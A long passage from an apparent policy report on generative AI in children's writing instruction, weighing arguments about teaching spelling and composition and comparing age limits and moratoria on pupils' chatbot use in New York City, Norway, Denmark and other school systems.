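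Students who can choose how to use AI may use it quite differently. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment with undergraduates, essays written with access to AI were no more alike than essays written without it. More than half of the students with access asked ChatGPT to explain concepts, and only 29% asked it to draft. In *NIRVANA* (2026), a study of students with unrestricted access to ChatGPT, the largest group wrote mostly on their own. Essays with more AI text tended to be more formal and use more complex words. How similar essays are therefore seems to depend largely on how much of the wording and structure students take from the AI.

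There is less evidence for school pupils. The Hong Kong texts written with newer models were more uniformly cheerful, and both story ideas that the Norwegian chatbot gave one thirteen-year-old began with a discovery in an attic. Younger children may be more likely to keep such an idea, because they have read fewer stories and may not recognise it as a stock one. A teacher who reads all thirty stories from a class would notice if ten of them started in an attic, even if every child had followed the rules and typed every word.

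## Which parts of writing still need to be taught

Some educators argue that if a program can spell, punctuate and build sentences, schools could spend less time teaching these skills and more time on ideas and on writing for readers. They question whether children should learn to write stories themselves, including the spelling. Teachers take this for granted when they ask whether a child really wrote a story.

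### The case for teaching less transcription

Fuster Rabella's OECD paper uses writing as a case study of how AI might change what schools teach. He argues that handwriting and spelling burden beginners, that software can now do both, and that young children who dictate write more and better. Lessons could therefore spend less time on these skills and more on planning, organising and rethinking a text, and fitting it to its readers. Pupils could use some of the time saved to discuss their drafts with one another.

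He compares learning to write to a hurdle race, in which the runner is trying to express ideas clearly and the hurdles are spelling and legible handwriting. AI removes the hurdles, and its help with arguments and structure also makes the runner faster. The comparison assumes that children gain nothing from working on spelling and handwriting.

Better texts are weak grounds for changing lessons, since the Swiss pupils who dictated for 18 weeks did not end up writing measurably better than the control group. Schools could also give composition more time without any AI. Graham's *Effective Writing Instruction and the Limits of AI* reports that American pupils in grades 4 to 6 (about 9 to 12 years old) typically spend about 25 minutes a day on writing, including the teaching. Schools could add 15 minutes for planning without dropping spelling.

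*AI has rendered traditional writing skills obsolete. Education needs to adapt* (Brookings, 2025), a commentary by a teacher of undergraduate writing at UCLA, argues that schools should teach students to write with AI and evaluate the result. Most students, it argues, will never be novelists or lawyers. They will write progress reports, cover letters and instructions for feeding the cat, all of which AI can produce with a little supervision. This argument is about high school and college students, who can already write a sentence, so it doesn't settle what a seven-year-old should learn.

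### The robot story from start to finish

Fuster Rabella's robot project for grades 4 to 6 shows what the change might look like in a classroom. He based the version without AI on work by Graham and colleagues and devised the version with AI himself.

| Stage | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The class discusses what robots could do, using toys and pictures | The class discusses robots, and AI comments on the first ideas |
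| Drafting | Pupils draw and describe their robots, then write about becoming friends with them | AI produces the drawings and descriptions; pupils outline a story from them, and AI writes the first draft |
| Comments | A partner responds to the story | Classmates comment on plot, characters and clarity; the teacher and AI suggest what to rethink |
| Revising | Pupils rewrite, using the comments and their own judgement | Pupils choose which comments to follow and revise with AI |
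| Sharing | Pupils read aloud, revise again and can publish in a class book | AI reads the stories aloud, and the school puts them on its website |

The argument began with spelling and handwriting, but in this example the AI writes the first draft. A lesson based on the dictation research would have pupils tell their robot stories to a computer that wrote down their exact words.

In the AI version, pupils still discuss ideas, read each other's stories and decide which advice to take, and a ten-year-old who does this seriously will learn something about plot. But pupils learn it by editing a story they did not write. A child who has struggled to explain how she and a robot became friends is better able to notice when a classmate's story skips that part.

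### What happened with calculators

Fuster Rabella's main precedent is the calculator. When pocket calculators spread in the 1970s, critics feared that pupils would depend on them and never master arithmetic. Supporters wanted to spend less time on long sums and more on real problems. More than a decade after prices fell, some American parents who insisted that their schools buy computers still opposed calculators as a crutch, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Educators Adding Up Benefits of Calculators*. Schools changed quickly after that.

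| American pupils | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Middle school pupils with calculators in mathematics classes | About 20% (1986) | 81% (1992) |
| High school pupils with calculators in mathematics classes | Just over 25% (1986) | 92% (1992) |
| Eighth graders (about 13 or 14) who could use them in tests | 33% (1990) | 70% (1996) |

The content of math lessons also changed. In 1980 the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics called for less paper-and-pencil calculation with numbers of more than two digits, and more estimation and data interpretation. Topics such as probability and statistics later received more attention, and Fuster Rabella thinks calculators and computers probably helped.

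*The calculator analogy*, by Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, reviews four meta-analyses of calculators and other computer tools in mathematics and finds that results generally held steady or improved modestly. The gains were largest when teachers designed lessons around the calculator. Pupils who practised with calculators but took tests without them gained little and lost nothing. By contrast, the Turkish pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did worse on a test without it than pupils who had never had one.

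Primary schools were much slower to accept calculators. In 1990, a third of eighth graders could use them in tests, but only 2% of fourth graders (about 9 or 10 years old) could, according to *Calculators and Computers*, a brief from the American government's education statistics agency, NCES. The Nation's Report Card's *Classroom Context* reports that as late as 2011, about 72% of fourth graders had teachers who never allowed calculators in tests. The Nation's Report Card also shows that fourth graders who never used them in tests scored 242 on the 2009 national assessment, against 208 for those who always did. However, the two groups may have differed in other ways, and weaker pupils may have relied on calculators more.

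The calculator is a poor precedent for no longer teaching young children basic skills. Most American schools kept calculators out of nine-year-olds' tests, and arithmetic stayed in the curriculum. Even the 1980 recommendations still had children do small sums by hand. In writing, the equivalent might be to expect every child to spell "because" and "friend" unaided but let a spell checker handle "rhythm".

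### Why a chatbot is not a calculator for words

Lodge, Yang and colleagues conclude in *It's not like a calculator* that calculators are not a suitable model for how pupils will learn with generative AI. In *Generative AI is not a 'calculator for words'*, the linguist Celeste Rodriguez Louro (2025) also rejects as misleading the description of ChatGPT as "a calculator for words" by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

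Voinea and colleagues explain the difference by dividing a task into input, transformation and output. Friends who split a restaurant bill with a calculator choose which numbers to add, decide to divide the total, and check that the answer makes sense. The calculator automates only the transformation, in this case the arithmetic, and leaves the reasoning to them. A chatbot can take part in all three stages.

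If the twelve-year-old who thinks school should start later uses a spell checker, the closest writing tool to a calculator, it corrects the words she has chosen. A chatbot can suggest what to argue, write the argument and judge whether it is convincing, much as if a calculator could read the problem, choose the method and explain the answer.

Fuster Rabella recognises this difference but treats it mainly as an advantage, since pupils get help with composition too. The difference also makes the history of calculators much less reassuring. Calculators freed pupils from computation so that they could reason, but a chatbot can do the reasoning as well. The meta-analyses cover tools that left the reasoning to pupils, so they are better evidence for spell checkers and dictation than for AI-written drafts.

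### Handwriting, spelling and reading

The handwriting and spelling lessons that schools would cut make children's texts longer and better, and the debate over them began before chatbots. Education Week (2002) reported that American schools had spent about 30 years playing down formal spelling and handwriting lessons in favour of brief help when problems came up during real writing. Research by Graham and others suggested that this was a mistake, at least for the weakest spellers and writers.

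Graham (on Science of Reading: The Podcast) and Fuster Rabella both describe how trouble with handwriting and spelling puts children off writing. Fuster Rabella proposes handing transcription to AI, while Graham would teach the child to spell.

Software could end the frustration sooner. But Graham counts spelling as a thinking skill, along with building sentences. A child deciding between "their" and "there" has to work out what the sentence means, and one who learns that "sign" has a g because of "signature" also learns something about how words are related.

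A more serious worry is that teaching less spelling and handwriting could harm children's reading. Spelling practice strengthens their knowledge of how letters represent sounds, and handwriting lessons help them recognise letters quickly. Fuster Rabella offers several replies. Researchers disagree about why handwriting helps, and if the benefit comes from seeing letters in many forms, a screen could provide it. The value of spelling lessons may depend on the language. Schools have also traditionally taught reading and writing separately, so children can learn to read without relying on writing lessons.

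The point about language gives his case little support in English-speaking countries, because he reports that spelling lessons may matter more for early reading in languages such as English, where spelling follows sound less predictably than in Spanish or Finnish. The other replies show that schools could teach reading in other ways, but not that they would do it as well. Graham also reports that having pupils write more improves their reading comprehension, even on state tests, where gains are hard to achieve. If AI took over most of the writing, pupils could lose more than the reading benefit of spelling lessons.

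Fuster Rabella then asks whether reading and writing will stay as central as they have been. In the OECD's 2018 tests, 49% of 15-year-olds said they read only if they have to, and 29% called reading a waste of time. He suggests that people may be returning to listening, speaking and watching, and that the time schools spend on literacy may eventually become harder to justify. He calls these questions speculative. A school could just as reasonably respond to these figures by teaching more reading.

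### Writing as a way of thinking

Many writing teachers would keep teaching composition even if AI wrote every business letter, because they believe people work out what they think by writing it down. *Beyond Detection* (2026) describes writing as the act through which people learn to think clearly. The cognitive psychologist Ronald Kellogg calls writing "a technology for thinking" in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *What do students lose when they stop writing?* (2026).

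Graham explains that a writer starts with a fuzzy idea and has to make it clear enough for a reader, which can sharpen it. Taking notes or writing a summary forces a pupil to decide what matters. He cites a meta-analysis of pupils from kindergarten to grade 12 (about ages 5 to 18), which found that writing about science, social studies and mathematics improved understanding and recall.

Fuster Rabella accepts that writing helps people think, but concludes that it is "not an indispensable element" of thinking or building knowledge. Pupils can also learn by recalling facts from memory, explaining an idea aloud, teaching it to someone else or drawing a diagram. AI could help by setting quizzes or playing a classmate who needs an explanation. Some common kinds of school writing, such as copying notes word for word, do little for learning. He also notes that people once had similar fears about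 search engines harming memory, and that schools responded by asking pupils to evaluate information rather than just recall it.

He is probably right about learning a subject. A pupil can learn why the Montgomery bus boycott succeeded by explaining it to a friend who keeps asking questions, and Graham's meta-analysis doesn't show that writing is the only way. But a pupil who never writes the explanation down gets no practice in making it clear to a reader who can't ask questions. Writing it down also lets the pupil reread it and notice, for example, that the second reason contradicts the first.

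The value of alternatives to writing, such as explaining aloud, also depends on how schools use them. A teacher can collect 30 written explanations but can't listen closely to 30 spoken ones at the same time. Pupils could all explain things to a chatbot at once, provided that they don't ask it to explain instead.

Graham cautions, in the New York Times article that The Philadelphia Inquirer republished, that pupils lose something when they hand any part of writing to AI, because they develop intellectually at every stage, from finding ideas to polishing the final draft. A small loss may be acceptable, though. He is open to AI help with polishing, and in Tech & Learning's *Teaching Writing With AI Without Replacing Thinking* he advises pupils to put down their own ideas and write a first draft before they use it. Fuster Rabella thanks him as an expert reviewer, and much of the OECD case study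 rests on his research, so their disagreement is mostly about what schools should conclude from that research.

Graham also belonged to a group of writing experts who met at the University of California, Irvine, in 2025 to advise schools. They accepted some uses of AI, such as getting first comments on a draft, but urged schools not to reduce the time spent on writing. Although they expected writing to become less important at work, they argued that it sharpens the mind.

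The Brookings commentary accepts that unaided writing has mental benefits but predicts that people will give them up for efficiency, as they did with handwriting. In 1866, H. C. Spencer claimed that penmanship exercised "all the higher powers of the mind", yet most people now type. The comparison is a good reason to be wary of grand claims for any school subject. But researchers have tested whether writing improves learning, and the commentary cites no such test of Spencer's claim.

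The same commentary argues that people can judge writing without being good writers, just as someone who can't play the piano can tell a skilled pianist from an unskilled one. That may be enough to reject a bad cover letter, but Graham's example requires more skill. A writer who is unhappy with a sentence asks AI for three alternatives, then has to decide which one says what they meant and will be clear to the reader. This is closer to the work of a piano teacher, who has to hear what is wrong and know how to fix it.

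### Prompting as a new subject

If pupils write with AI, schools may have to teach them how to instruct it. In the SPACE framework, which Fuster Rabella describes, prompting replaces drafting. The writer sets goals, prompts the AI, assesses its output, selects the best parts and edits them. Teaching these skills could use up the time that pupils save on spelling, and pupils who prompt badly could fall behind, as poor spellers do now.

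His main reply is that good prompting resembles good writing. Telling a chatbot who the readers are is like setting a goal for a text, giving it examples is like learning from a model essay, and breaking a task into steps is like planning. He also expects better AI models to work with less careful prompts. Together, these points suggest that schools need few separate prompting lessons. A child who has learned to think about readers and plan a text will be able to write a good prompt, and purely technical tricks will soon be out of date.

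This weakens the argument that pupils must write with AI at school because they will do so at work. Christodoulou (2025), in *Education isn't working*, argues that using AI in class will leave pupils less able to do jobs that use AI. At work the aim is to finish a task quickly, but at school it is to learn from doing it. She also points out that employers pay little for skills that technology has made easy, so if anyone can get a decent report from a chatbot, the valuable employees will be those who can see what is wrong with it.

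### Basic skills first, AI later

The rival principle is that pupils should learn a skill before they let a tool do it for them. In *Generative AI as a Learning Technology*, Bruff (2023) recounts a colleague's argument that first-year college students should not use ChatGPT to outline their essays, because they still need to learn to outline. The colleague compared them to kindergartners, who need some numeracy before they can do anything useful with a calculator.

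As this example shows, the principle is difficult to apply because people disagree about which skills are basic. Fuster Rabella includes spelling among the skills a machine could take over, while Bruff's colleague would still have an eighteen-year-old outline without one. If every part of writing is basic, students might never reach the point where they can hand skills over to a machine, since people go on improving as writers into adulthood.

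Schools could judge each skill separately and let pupils use tools only for those they have largely learned. A pupil who can spell most everyday words could use a spell checker, while one who has just started to learn paragraphing would plan paragraphs without help. This fits what is known about cognitive offloading, because pupils hand over only work that no longer teaches them much. But it is hard to manage in a class of 30 children at different stages, so a school may prefer a simple age rule, as some countries do.

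The principle can also be unfair to weaker pupils. In the early 1990s, NCES asked whether making pupils prove they could compute on paper before using calculators would widen the gap between stronger and weaker pupils. Similarly, a ten-year-old who spells badly might wait years for a tool that would help her show what she can do, while her classmates moved on to more interesting work. Pupils with dyslexia shouldn't have to pass a spelling test to use assistive technology.

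Fuster Rabella concedes that there may be value in children developing basic transcription skills before they hand them over entirely, just as pupils usually master basic arithmetic before they use calculators. The dispute is therefore about timing and amount, and about whether AI should also write sentences and drafts.

### Evidence that could decide between them

Nobody seems to have run the trial that would settle this. It would have to begin at about age seven, when transcription is hardest, and last several years. Researchers would assign schools at random to three programmes:

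- Pupils learn handwriting and spelling as they do now, with no AI until about age 11.
- Software handles spelling and handwriting from the start, and teachers spend the time saved on planning, discussion and revision.
- Pupils have the first programme plus as much extra time for composition as the second provides.

The last programme, which gives pupils extra time but no AI, matters because pupils in the second might improve simply from more lessons on planning. If pupils in the last programme did just as well, schools would need longer writing lessons more than a chatbot.

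At the end, every pupil would write one story by hand and tell another aloud to an adult, who would write down their exact words. The spoken story would show whether pupils had learned to compose, even if they couldn't spell. Researchers would also test pupils' reading and their knowledge of a subject they had studied through writing or discussion. Some classes using software might also get AI-written drafts, as in the robot project, so that researchers could separate the effect of help with spelling from the effect of help with sentences.

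If the pupils who used software told better stories, read just as well and knew as much, the OECD argument would be largely right. If they fell behind in reading or in the spoken story, that would strongly support teaching the basic skills first. If they told better stories but spelled much worse, the trial alone couldn't decide the matter, because people would have to agree on how much spelling is worth. Fuster Rabella asks curriculum developers to be open to the possibility that some basics might move from "essential for all" to "optional for some".

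Without such a trial, it is safer to teach young children the basic skills first. Children who learned spelling they didn't need would have spent a few years on it, and they could still learn to use a chatbot quickly at 12. But if schools wrongly dropped the basics, some children would reach secondary school unable to write a paragraph and perhaps reading poorly, which is much harder to put right. This argument is weakest for children who find transcription so miserable that they stop writing. They could dictate some of their stories now and still have spelling lessons.

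## Age limits and bans on pupils' use

Several governments and school districts have set age limits for AI use, which take less work than deciding skill by skill when each pupil is ready. Most of these rules date from 2025 and 2026, and many keep pupils from using chatbots at school until they are about 13 or 14.

### What a ban can mean

These rules work in different ways, though newspapers tend to call them all bans. For example, an eleven-year-old might have written a story at school and want a chatbot to comment on it.

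When a school bans one product, pupils can't open it on the school's network, but another chatbot may still work. A ban by grade is much wider. It covers every generative AI tool for pupils below a certain year, including tools that only prompt pupils with questions and write nothing for them. If the rule allows only supervised use, a pupil can't consult a chatbot alone, but her teacher could put its comments on the board and ask the class which ones are worth following. If the government has only given advice, what pupils may do depends on how their municipality or head teacher interprets it.

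The rules also differ in which kinds and uses of AI they restrict. New York City Public Schools, the largest school system in the United States, restricts only generative AI that pupils use themselves, which it calls "student-facing". Pupils there can still use an ordinary spell checker, and teachers can still use AI to plan lessons.

### New York City's changes of course

New York has tried most of these approaches in under four years. At the start of 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the city blocked it on school networks, then lifted the block within months. David Banks, then chancellor of the city's schools, wrote that "knee-jerk fear and risk" had overlooked what AI could do for pupils and teachers, and that pupils would need to understand AI at work (Gioino, 2026, *Mamdani to New York City kids*). The city then set up an AI policy office (Klein, 2026, *New York, Los Angeles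 Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*).

In March 2026 New York City's school system published its first full AI guidance, which used a traffic-light system to sort uses into prohibited, cautious and permitted (New York City Public Schools, 2026). Prohibited uses included grading, counselling and monitoring behaviour, while recommended uses included brainstorming and drafting routine messages. These examples mostly concern adults. According to Gioino, the guidance left pupils' own use in a vague middle category, which gave teachers little help in deciding whether a ten-year-old could ask a chatbot for story ideas.

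The city asked for comments until 8 May and received many objections. In April more than 250 doctors, child development experts and advocacy organisations called for a five-year moratorium in all grades. Two months later a majority of the City Council asked for a two-year one. Kamar Samuels, the current chancellor, later acknowledged that the March policy had "missed the mark".

On 2 September 2026 Samuels and the mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced a one-year moratorium on schools' use of software with student-facing generative AI. It applies from 2-K, the city's programme for two-year-olds, through grade 8 (about 13 or 14 years old). *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (New York City Mayor's Office, 2026) puts the number of pupils affected at nearly 600,000, two-thirds of the system. City officials told reporters that they would switch off the generative features of about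 38 educational programs on school devices and drop any program whose AI they couldn't disconnect.

The moratorium does not apply to assistive technology required by a pupil's individual education plan, a legal document that sets out support for a pupil with a disability. Pupils who are still learning English also keep access to "necessary tools", and pupils on career courses may use AI where the course calls for it.

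High schools have three kinds of provision:

- Every pupil takes two 45-minute modules on how AI works, privacy, bias and suitable uses at school.
- Pupils on career courses may use AI under a teacher's supervision.
- Up to 50,000 pupils can join one of five pilots, in no more than five classes per school.

The pilot closest to writing lessons uses Quill, a program for close reading, analysing texts and supporting claims with evidence. Pupils in English classes will use it for at most 15 minutes a week, or about nine hours over a 36-week school year. If two-thirds of the system is about 600,000 pupils, the other 300,000 or so are in high school, so at most about one in six of them can join a pilot of any kind.

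Suppose the twelve-year-old who thinks school should start later lives in New York. No program at school may comment on her essay. Her teacher may use AI to plan the lesson, but not for grading the essay or for decisions about promotion or graduation. The policy is less clear on whether her teacher could paste the essay into an approved tool and pass on its suggestions, since it allows teachers to use AI for "instructional planning and operational tasks" and doesn't mention comments. At 14 she will get an hour and a half of lessons about AI, and perhaps a few minutes a week with Quill.

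At the same time, the city announced screen limits that may matter as much for writing as the moratorium. Children in grade 2 and below get no individual screen time. The recommended maximum is 30 minutes a day in grades 3 to 5 and 45 minutes in grades 6 to 8. A ten-year-old with half an hour of screen time for all subjects will probably do most writing on paper, where a teacher can see who wrote it. But a seven-year-old who finds handwriting exhausting can't dictate a story to a tablet unless the child's plan requires it or the city approves the activity.

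Los Angeles, the country's second-largest school district, announced a moratorium on the same day. Klein reports that it covers all pupils this school year, but only on devices the district owns. It restricts sixteen-year-olds' use of AI at school more than New York's rule does, but it doesn't apply to their own phones.

### Norway's recommendations

On 19 June 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, announced his government's position on pupils' use of AI. Reuters' headline, *Norway imposes near ban on AI in elementary school* (2026), was typical of coverage abroad, but The Decoder omitted "near" from its headline, *Norway bans generative AI tools in elementary schools*.

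The government itself spoke of recommendations. According to Digi.no's *Klar beskjed fra regjeringen*, a report on a Norwegian technology news site, it asked the Directorate for Education to send schools national advice along these lines:

- In grades 1 to 7 (about 6 to 13 years old), schools should in the main not give pupils access to AI.
- In grades 8 to 10 (about 13 to 16), schools can introduce it gradually and carefully, once teachers have learned enough about it themselves.
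- In upper secondary school, pupils should learn to use it sensibly, to prepare for further study and work.

Pupils who need AI-based tools will keep them. Kari Nessa Nordtun, the education minister, said good AI can help in some situations, such as language teaching, if it is used well.

Recommendations leave the decision with the municipalities that run most schools, although a municipality would need a good reason to ignore such clear advice. Nordtun's next initiative, in August, likewise asked municipalities and schools to ban AI glasses through their own rules of conduct. Digi.no's *Kunnskapsministeren ber skoler forby KI-briller* (2026) describes the request as following the government's existing line on AI.

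Norwegian policy therefore became firmer. Utdanningsdirektoratet's *Alderstilpasset bruk av KI* (2024) already advised schools to shield the youngest pupils, but it let the owners of each school judge whether offering AI made sense. Many evidently decided that it did, since 65% of primary school leaders and 89% of lower secondary leaders said in a 2025 survey that their pupils used AI.

The words "in the main" could matter a lot to researchers, because the University of Stavanger's chatbot project depends on giving AI to fifth- and sixth-graders, who are in the age group the government wants to shield. An exception for research would be sensible, because without one Norway would stop collecting the evidence it needs to review its advice.

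Reactions in Norway were mixed, though few people defended the old arrangement. Parliament had voted unanimously in May for clear, age-appropriate guidelines. The leader of Utdanningsforbundet, a teachers' union, welcomed clearer national guidelines but called removing access for all primary pupils "very intrusive", and wanted more discussion of when children should start learning about AI.

### Denmark's reversal

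Denmark's policy changed more than Norway's, and in less time. In June 2025 its education ministry, Undervisningsministeriet, published *Anbefalinger om brug af generativ AI i undervisningen i folkeskolen*, which advised teachers to use generative AI only where it made educational sense and to discuss with pupils how and when to use it. The recommendations included sample exercises for Danish, English and science. Eurydice's *Denmark* (2025), a summary from the European Commission's education policy network, describes their purpose as encouraging the use of AI in teaching.

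Jyllands-Posten's *Minister* (2026) reports that the Danish authorities issued new guidelines on 25 November 2026, under which teaching in primary and lower secondary school should normally take place without generative AI. Pupils should use it in schoolwork no earlier than grade 7 (about age 13), and then only where it helps them learn the subject. From grade 4 they should learn what the technology is. The newspaper notes that the guidelines do not amount to a general ban.

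The education minister, Magnus Heunicke, said that children must learn to read, write and do arithmetic themselves. Norwegian ministers had used almost the same words in June.

### Other systems

Under a framework that France's education ministry published in June 2025, primary pupils learn about AI without using generative tools. From the *quatrième* (about 13 years old), pupils can use them under a teacher's supervision. Those in upper secondary school can work more independently within limits that the teacher sets. A pupil commits fraud under the framework by having AI do an assignment without the teacher's permission and without reworking the result. This gives French teachers a default rule, which many American states have not provided.

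Guidelines issued by China's education ministry in May 2025 forbid primary pupils (about 6 to 12 years old) to use open-ended text generation on their own, but allow teachers to use generative AI with them in class. Japan's education ministry has not set a fixed ban. Its 2023 guidance advised caution with children under 13, according to The Decoder, and a revision in December 2024 again left primary schools to judge carefully.

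| System | Pupils' own use | Force | Exceptions, and what younger pupils may do | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, September 2026 | None up to grade 8 (about 13 or 14); limited in high school | Binding on city schools for one year | Disability tools, necessary tools for English learners, career courses | Human contact; children should work through difficulty themselves |
| Norway, June 2026 | Generally none in grades 1 to 7 (about 6 to 13); careful use in grades 8 to 10 | National recommendations | Tools for pupils who need them; lessons about AI | Reading, writing and arithmetic come first |
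| Denmark, November 2026 | None before grade 7 (about 13) | National guidelines | Lessons about AI from grade 4 | A solid foundation in each subject |
| France, June 2025 | Supervised from about 13; more independent from about 15 | National framework | Lessons about AI | Pupils should understand AI before they use it |
| China, May 2025 | No independent text generation in primary school (about 6 to 12) | Ministry guidelines | Use led by a teacher | Pupils should not come to rely on AI |
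| Japan, 2023 and 2024 | Caution in primary school (about 6 to 12) | Advice to schools | Schools decide | Children need digital skills and judgement first |

Other governments want more pupils to use AI, though usually not the youngest. Estonia's AI Leap programme began in September 2025 with about 20,000 pupils in grades 10 and 11 (about 16 to 18 years old), after training their teachers. Norway also wants pupils of that age to learn to use AI, so the two countries differ mainly in how fast they want to move and how much they will spend. More than 250 American chief executives have signed a letter calling for compulsory computer science and AI classes in high school, which New York's moratorium does not cover.

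Public schools in the United Arab Emirates have taught AI as a subject from kindergarten to grade 12 since the 2025–26 school year, though six-year-olds don't necessarily use chatbots in these lessons. Denmark now wants ten-year-olds to learn about AI too. Croatia adopted a national framework with AI curricula in schools, and Cedefop's *Croatia* (2026) lists more personalised learning and limits on overuse among the country's possible future priorities. In the United States, President Trump signed an order in April 2025 directing federal agencies to support AI training and classroom resources, but he does not control schools in New York or Los Angeles.

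### Why 13

Four of the six systems in the table change their rules at around 13 or 14, and the other two treat the end of primary school as the important boundary. No finding about writing explains these choices. Companies took the age of 13 from American privacy law for their terms of use. It is also close to when many children change schools or get specialist teachers for each subject, so it is convenient for administrators.

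A good rule on using AI for writing would depend on whether pupils can already spell common words, build sentences and plan a short text. Many thirteen-year-olds can, but in the Korean classes of 13- and 14-year-olds, most pupils struggled to write a full sentence in English. They would be old enough to use AI under the Danish and French rules, even though they are still beginners.

### Reasons that rest on evidence

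Støre's main reason was that uncritical use of AI makes it more likely that pupils will skip important steps in learning. The Turkish mathematics trial and the Chinese exam results support this claim about cognitive offloading.

The evidence supporting age limits comes from older pupils than the ones Norway is shielding. The losses in China were larger in lower secondary school, when Norway and Denmark allow pupils to start using AI, than in upper secondary. The evidence therefore supports caution with fourteen-year-olds more than it supports a ban that ends just before that age. New York's ban, which runs through grade 8, covers more of the relevant ages.

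Utdanningsdirektoratet had made a narrower point in its earlier advice, calling it obvious that pupils who replace their own writing with AI text miss out on learning. This is hard to dispute, but it doesn't apply to a chatbot that only asks questions, because such a chatbot doesn't replace the pupil's text.

Ministers also cited falling school results. One in four Norwegian pupils reads below the level that the OECD considers the minimum for further study and work. But The Decoder reports that Støre said results have declined since around 2015, seven years before ChatGPT appeared. Støre blamed phones, screens and algorithms for part of the decline. The decline is a good reason to spend more time on reading and writing, but it isn't evidence that chatbots contributed to it.

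Nordtun's reason, reported by the public broadcaster NRK in *Støre vil ha KI ut av barneskolen* (Elster, 2026), was that the youngest pupils lack the knowledge, critical reflection and self-regulation to use AI well. The small studies of primary pupils mostly support this. But many British pupils aged 13 to 16 admit to copying AI's answers, so her reasoning doesn't distinguish very sharply between a twelve-year-old and a fifteen-year-old. It also applies far more to a child using a chatbot alone than to a class discussing one with a teacher.

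New York's officials put more weight on relationships with teachers and classmates. The Korean writing lessons provide a little evidence for this, because the AI tool seemed to replace some of the help that pupils got from their teacher and classmates. Mamdani's other complaint, that companies want children's data and money, has nothing to do with writing. If it is right, it is just as good a reason to protect the 50,000 high school pupils in the pilots. Kelly Clancy, a parent who leads a campaign group on AI in schools, called them "guinea pigs for big tech" for this reason.

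### The argument from precaution

The case for banning AI use by children under about 12 rests mostly on precaution. Mamdani said he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits elementary and middle school pupils, apart from research paid for by companies that would profit. He is close to right if "benefits" means that children write better on their own afterwards. But there is also hardly any good evidence that chatbots harm children of this age, so his remark alone can't settle what a school should do.

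Where evidence is lacking, the precautionary case for age limits and bans rests on a judgement that pupils can easily make up for a late start with chatbots but not for a poor start in writing. The same judgement favours teaching basic skills first.

Supporters add that schools have made this mistake before. Nordtun warned against repeating what happened when schools gave digital devices to the youngest pupils uncritically. Leonie Haimson of the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy pointed out that schools took more than ten years to ban phones. These are reasonable warnings about how institutions behave, but a tablet full of games is very different from a chatbot that asks a child where her character is going, so the comparison can't show what effect the chatbot will have.

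The argument for making pupils wait is weakest for those who would lose something by waiting, such as a child whose teacher has no time to comment on her writing. But a school could meet that need with more teaching time, so how much she would lose depends on what the school would do if she couldn't use AI.

Precaution also gives no basis for deciding how long to wait. The same worry has led campaigners in New York to ask for pauses of five years and of two, while the city chose one year. A pause needs some idea of what finding would end it, and neither New York nor Norway has named one. The obvious candidate is a trial showing that children who used a particular tool for a term then wrote better by hand than classmates who hadn't.

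A trial of generative AI with young children can only take place where they are allowed to use it. If every cautious school system bars them, the evidence will come from less scrupulous places or from companies. Cautious systems could avoid this by letting a few schools take part in well-designed studies, with parents' consent.

### Use at home

School rules apply only at school, but much of the use that worries researchers happens elsewhere. In the Danish ministry's latest survey, 44% of pupils in grades 6 and 8 (about 12 and 14 years old) used AI for school tasks, either in lessons or at home. Of these, 23% used it to get the answer without doing the task themselves, or about one in ten of all the pupils surveyed.

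Critics' best argument against grade bars is that a city could enforce one perfectly without affecting the most harmful use of AI. The large exam losses in China came from pupils doing homework unsupervised with tools they had chosen. A bar at school instead removes supervised use, where a teacher has chosen the tool and set the task.

School rules and children's use of AI at home may, however, be connected. Parents who want to say no at home may find it easier if the school does too, and a teacher who knows that homework may come from a chatbot can move writing into lessons, where the rule does apply. Nobody seems to have measured whether children in places with strict school rules use AI less at home, so the Danish survey will be worth repeating in a year or two.

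Critics also argue that children who will use chatbots anyway should learn at school how to use them well. This argument is persuasive for fourteen-year-olds, who can learn to ask a chatbot for questions rather than paragraphs. It is less persuasive for younger children, who don't yet know enough about writing to prompt well. Norway and Denmark have reached a sensible compromise, since both want children to learn about AI before they use it at school. For example, ten-year-olds can critique a printed story written by a chatbot without using the chatbot themselves.

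### Unequal access

Jean-Claude Brizard, head of Digital Promise, a non-profit concerned with technology and fairness, told Klein that New York's policy would hurt poor children most. He argued that middle- and upper-income families will give their children technology and the chance to learn it, while poor children will have to do without.

Alpha School, a private school in New York that charges close to $65,000 a year, is an extreme example of teaching with AI. Its pupils learn academic subjects in two hours a day with AI tutoring software. The school claims that they rank in the top 1% or 2% nationally, but it doesn't have to report its results to the state, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the software or the pupils' families explain those results.

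Brizard's argument works only if using AI early teaches children something worth having. A pupil who starts at 14 probably won't be much less skilled with chatbots than one who started at 9, because the products change every few months and have become easier to use. There isn't yet evidence that using AI improves young children's writing. In the Chinese county, the pupils with access to AI did worse, so being left out would have been an advantage.

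Unequal help at home seems a more serious problem. A child with nobody at home to read her draft may have only a free chatbot that writes the essay for her, and keeping a well-designed tool out of school does nothing for her. She would gain most from an after-school hour with an adult. New York's policy applies the same limits on AI to outside groups that teach in its school buildings during the school day, but it doesn't provide that extra hour.

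The exemptions can be unequal too. A pupil with unidentified dyslexia has no education plan, and so no right to dictate under one. Schools have to decide for themselves when a translation tool is "necessary" for pupils learning English, so the rule takes careful judgement to apply to the pupils who depend on it most.

### What New York can learn in a year

The Technology in Schools Coalition, a new body of pupils, parents, teachers, officials and experts, will advise the city and deliver recommendations in April 2027. The mayor's office expects it to assess both the moratorium and the pilots. The school system says it is developing "a limited evaluation plan" for the pilots.

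The effects of the moratorium will be hard to measure. The moratorium covers every public school pupil up to grade 8, so the city has no similar group still using AI to compare them with, and by April it will have lasted only about seven months. The pilots involve only pupils in grades 9 to 12, so the city can't learn from them whether a ten-year-old should get comments from a chatbot.

The city could still use the pilot classes to answer a useful question about fourteen- to eighteen-year-olds, if it designs the pilots for that. Each school can have at most five pilot classes, so some schools will probably have more classes that want a place than they can accept. The city could choose the classes by lottery, then have the winning and losing classes write an essay by hand on the same new topic in the spring. Without a lottery, the keenest teachers will get the tools, and nobody will know whether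 their pupils improved because of Quill or because of their teachers.

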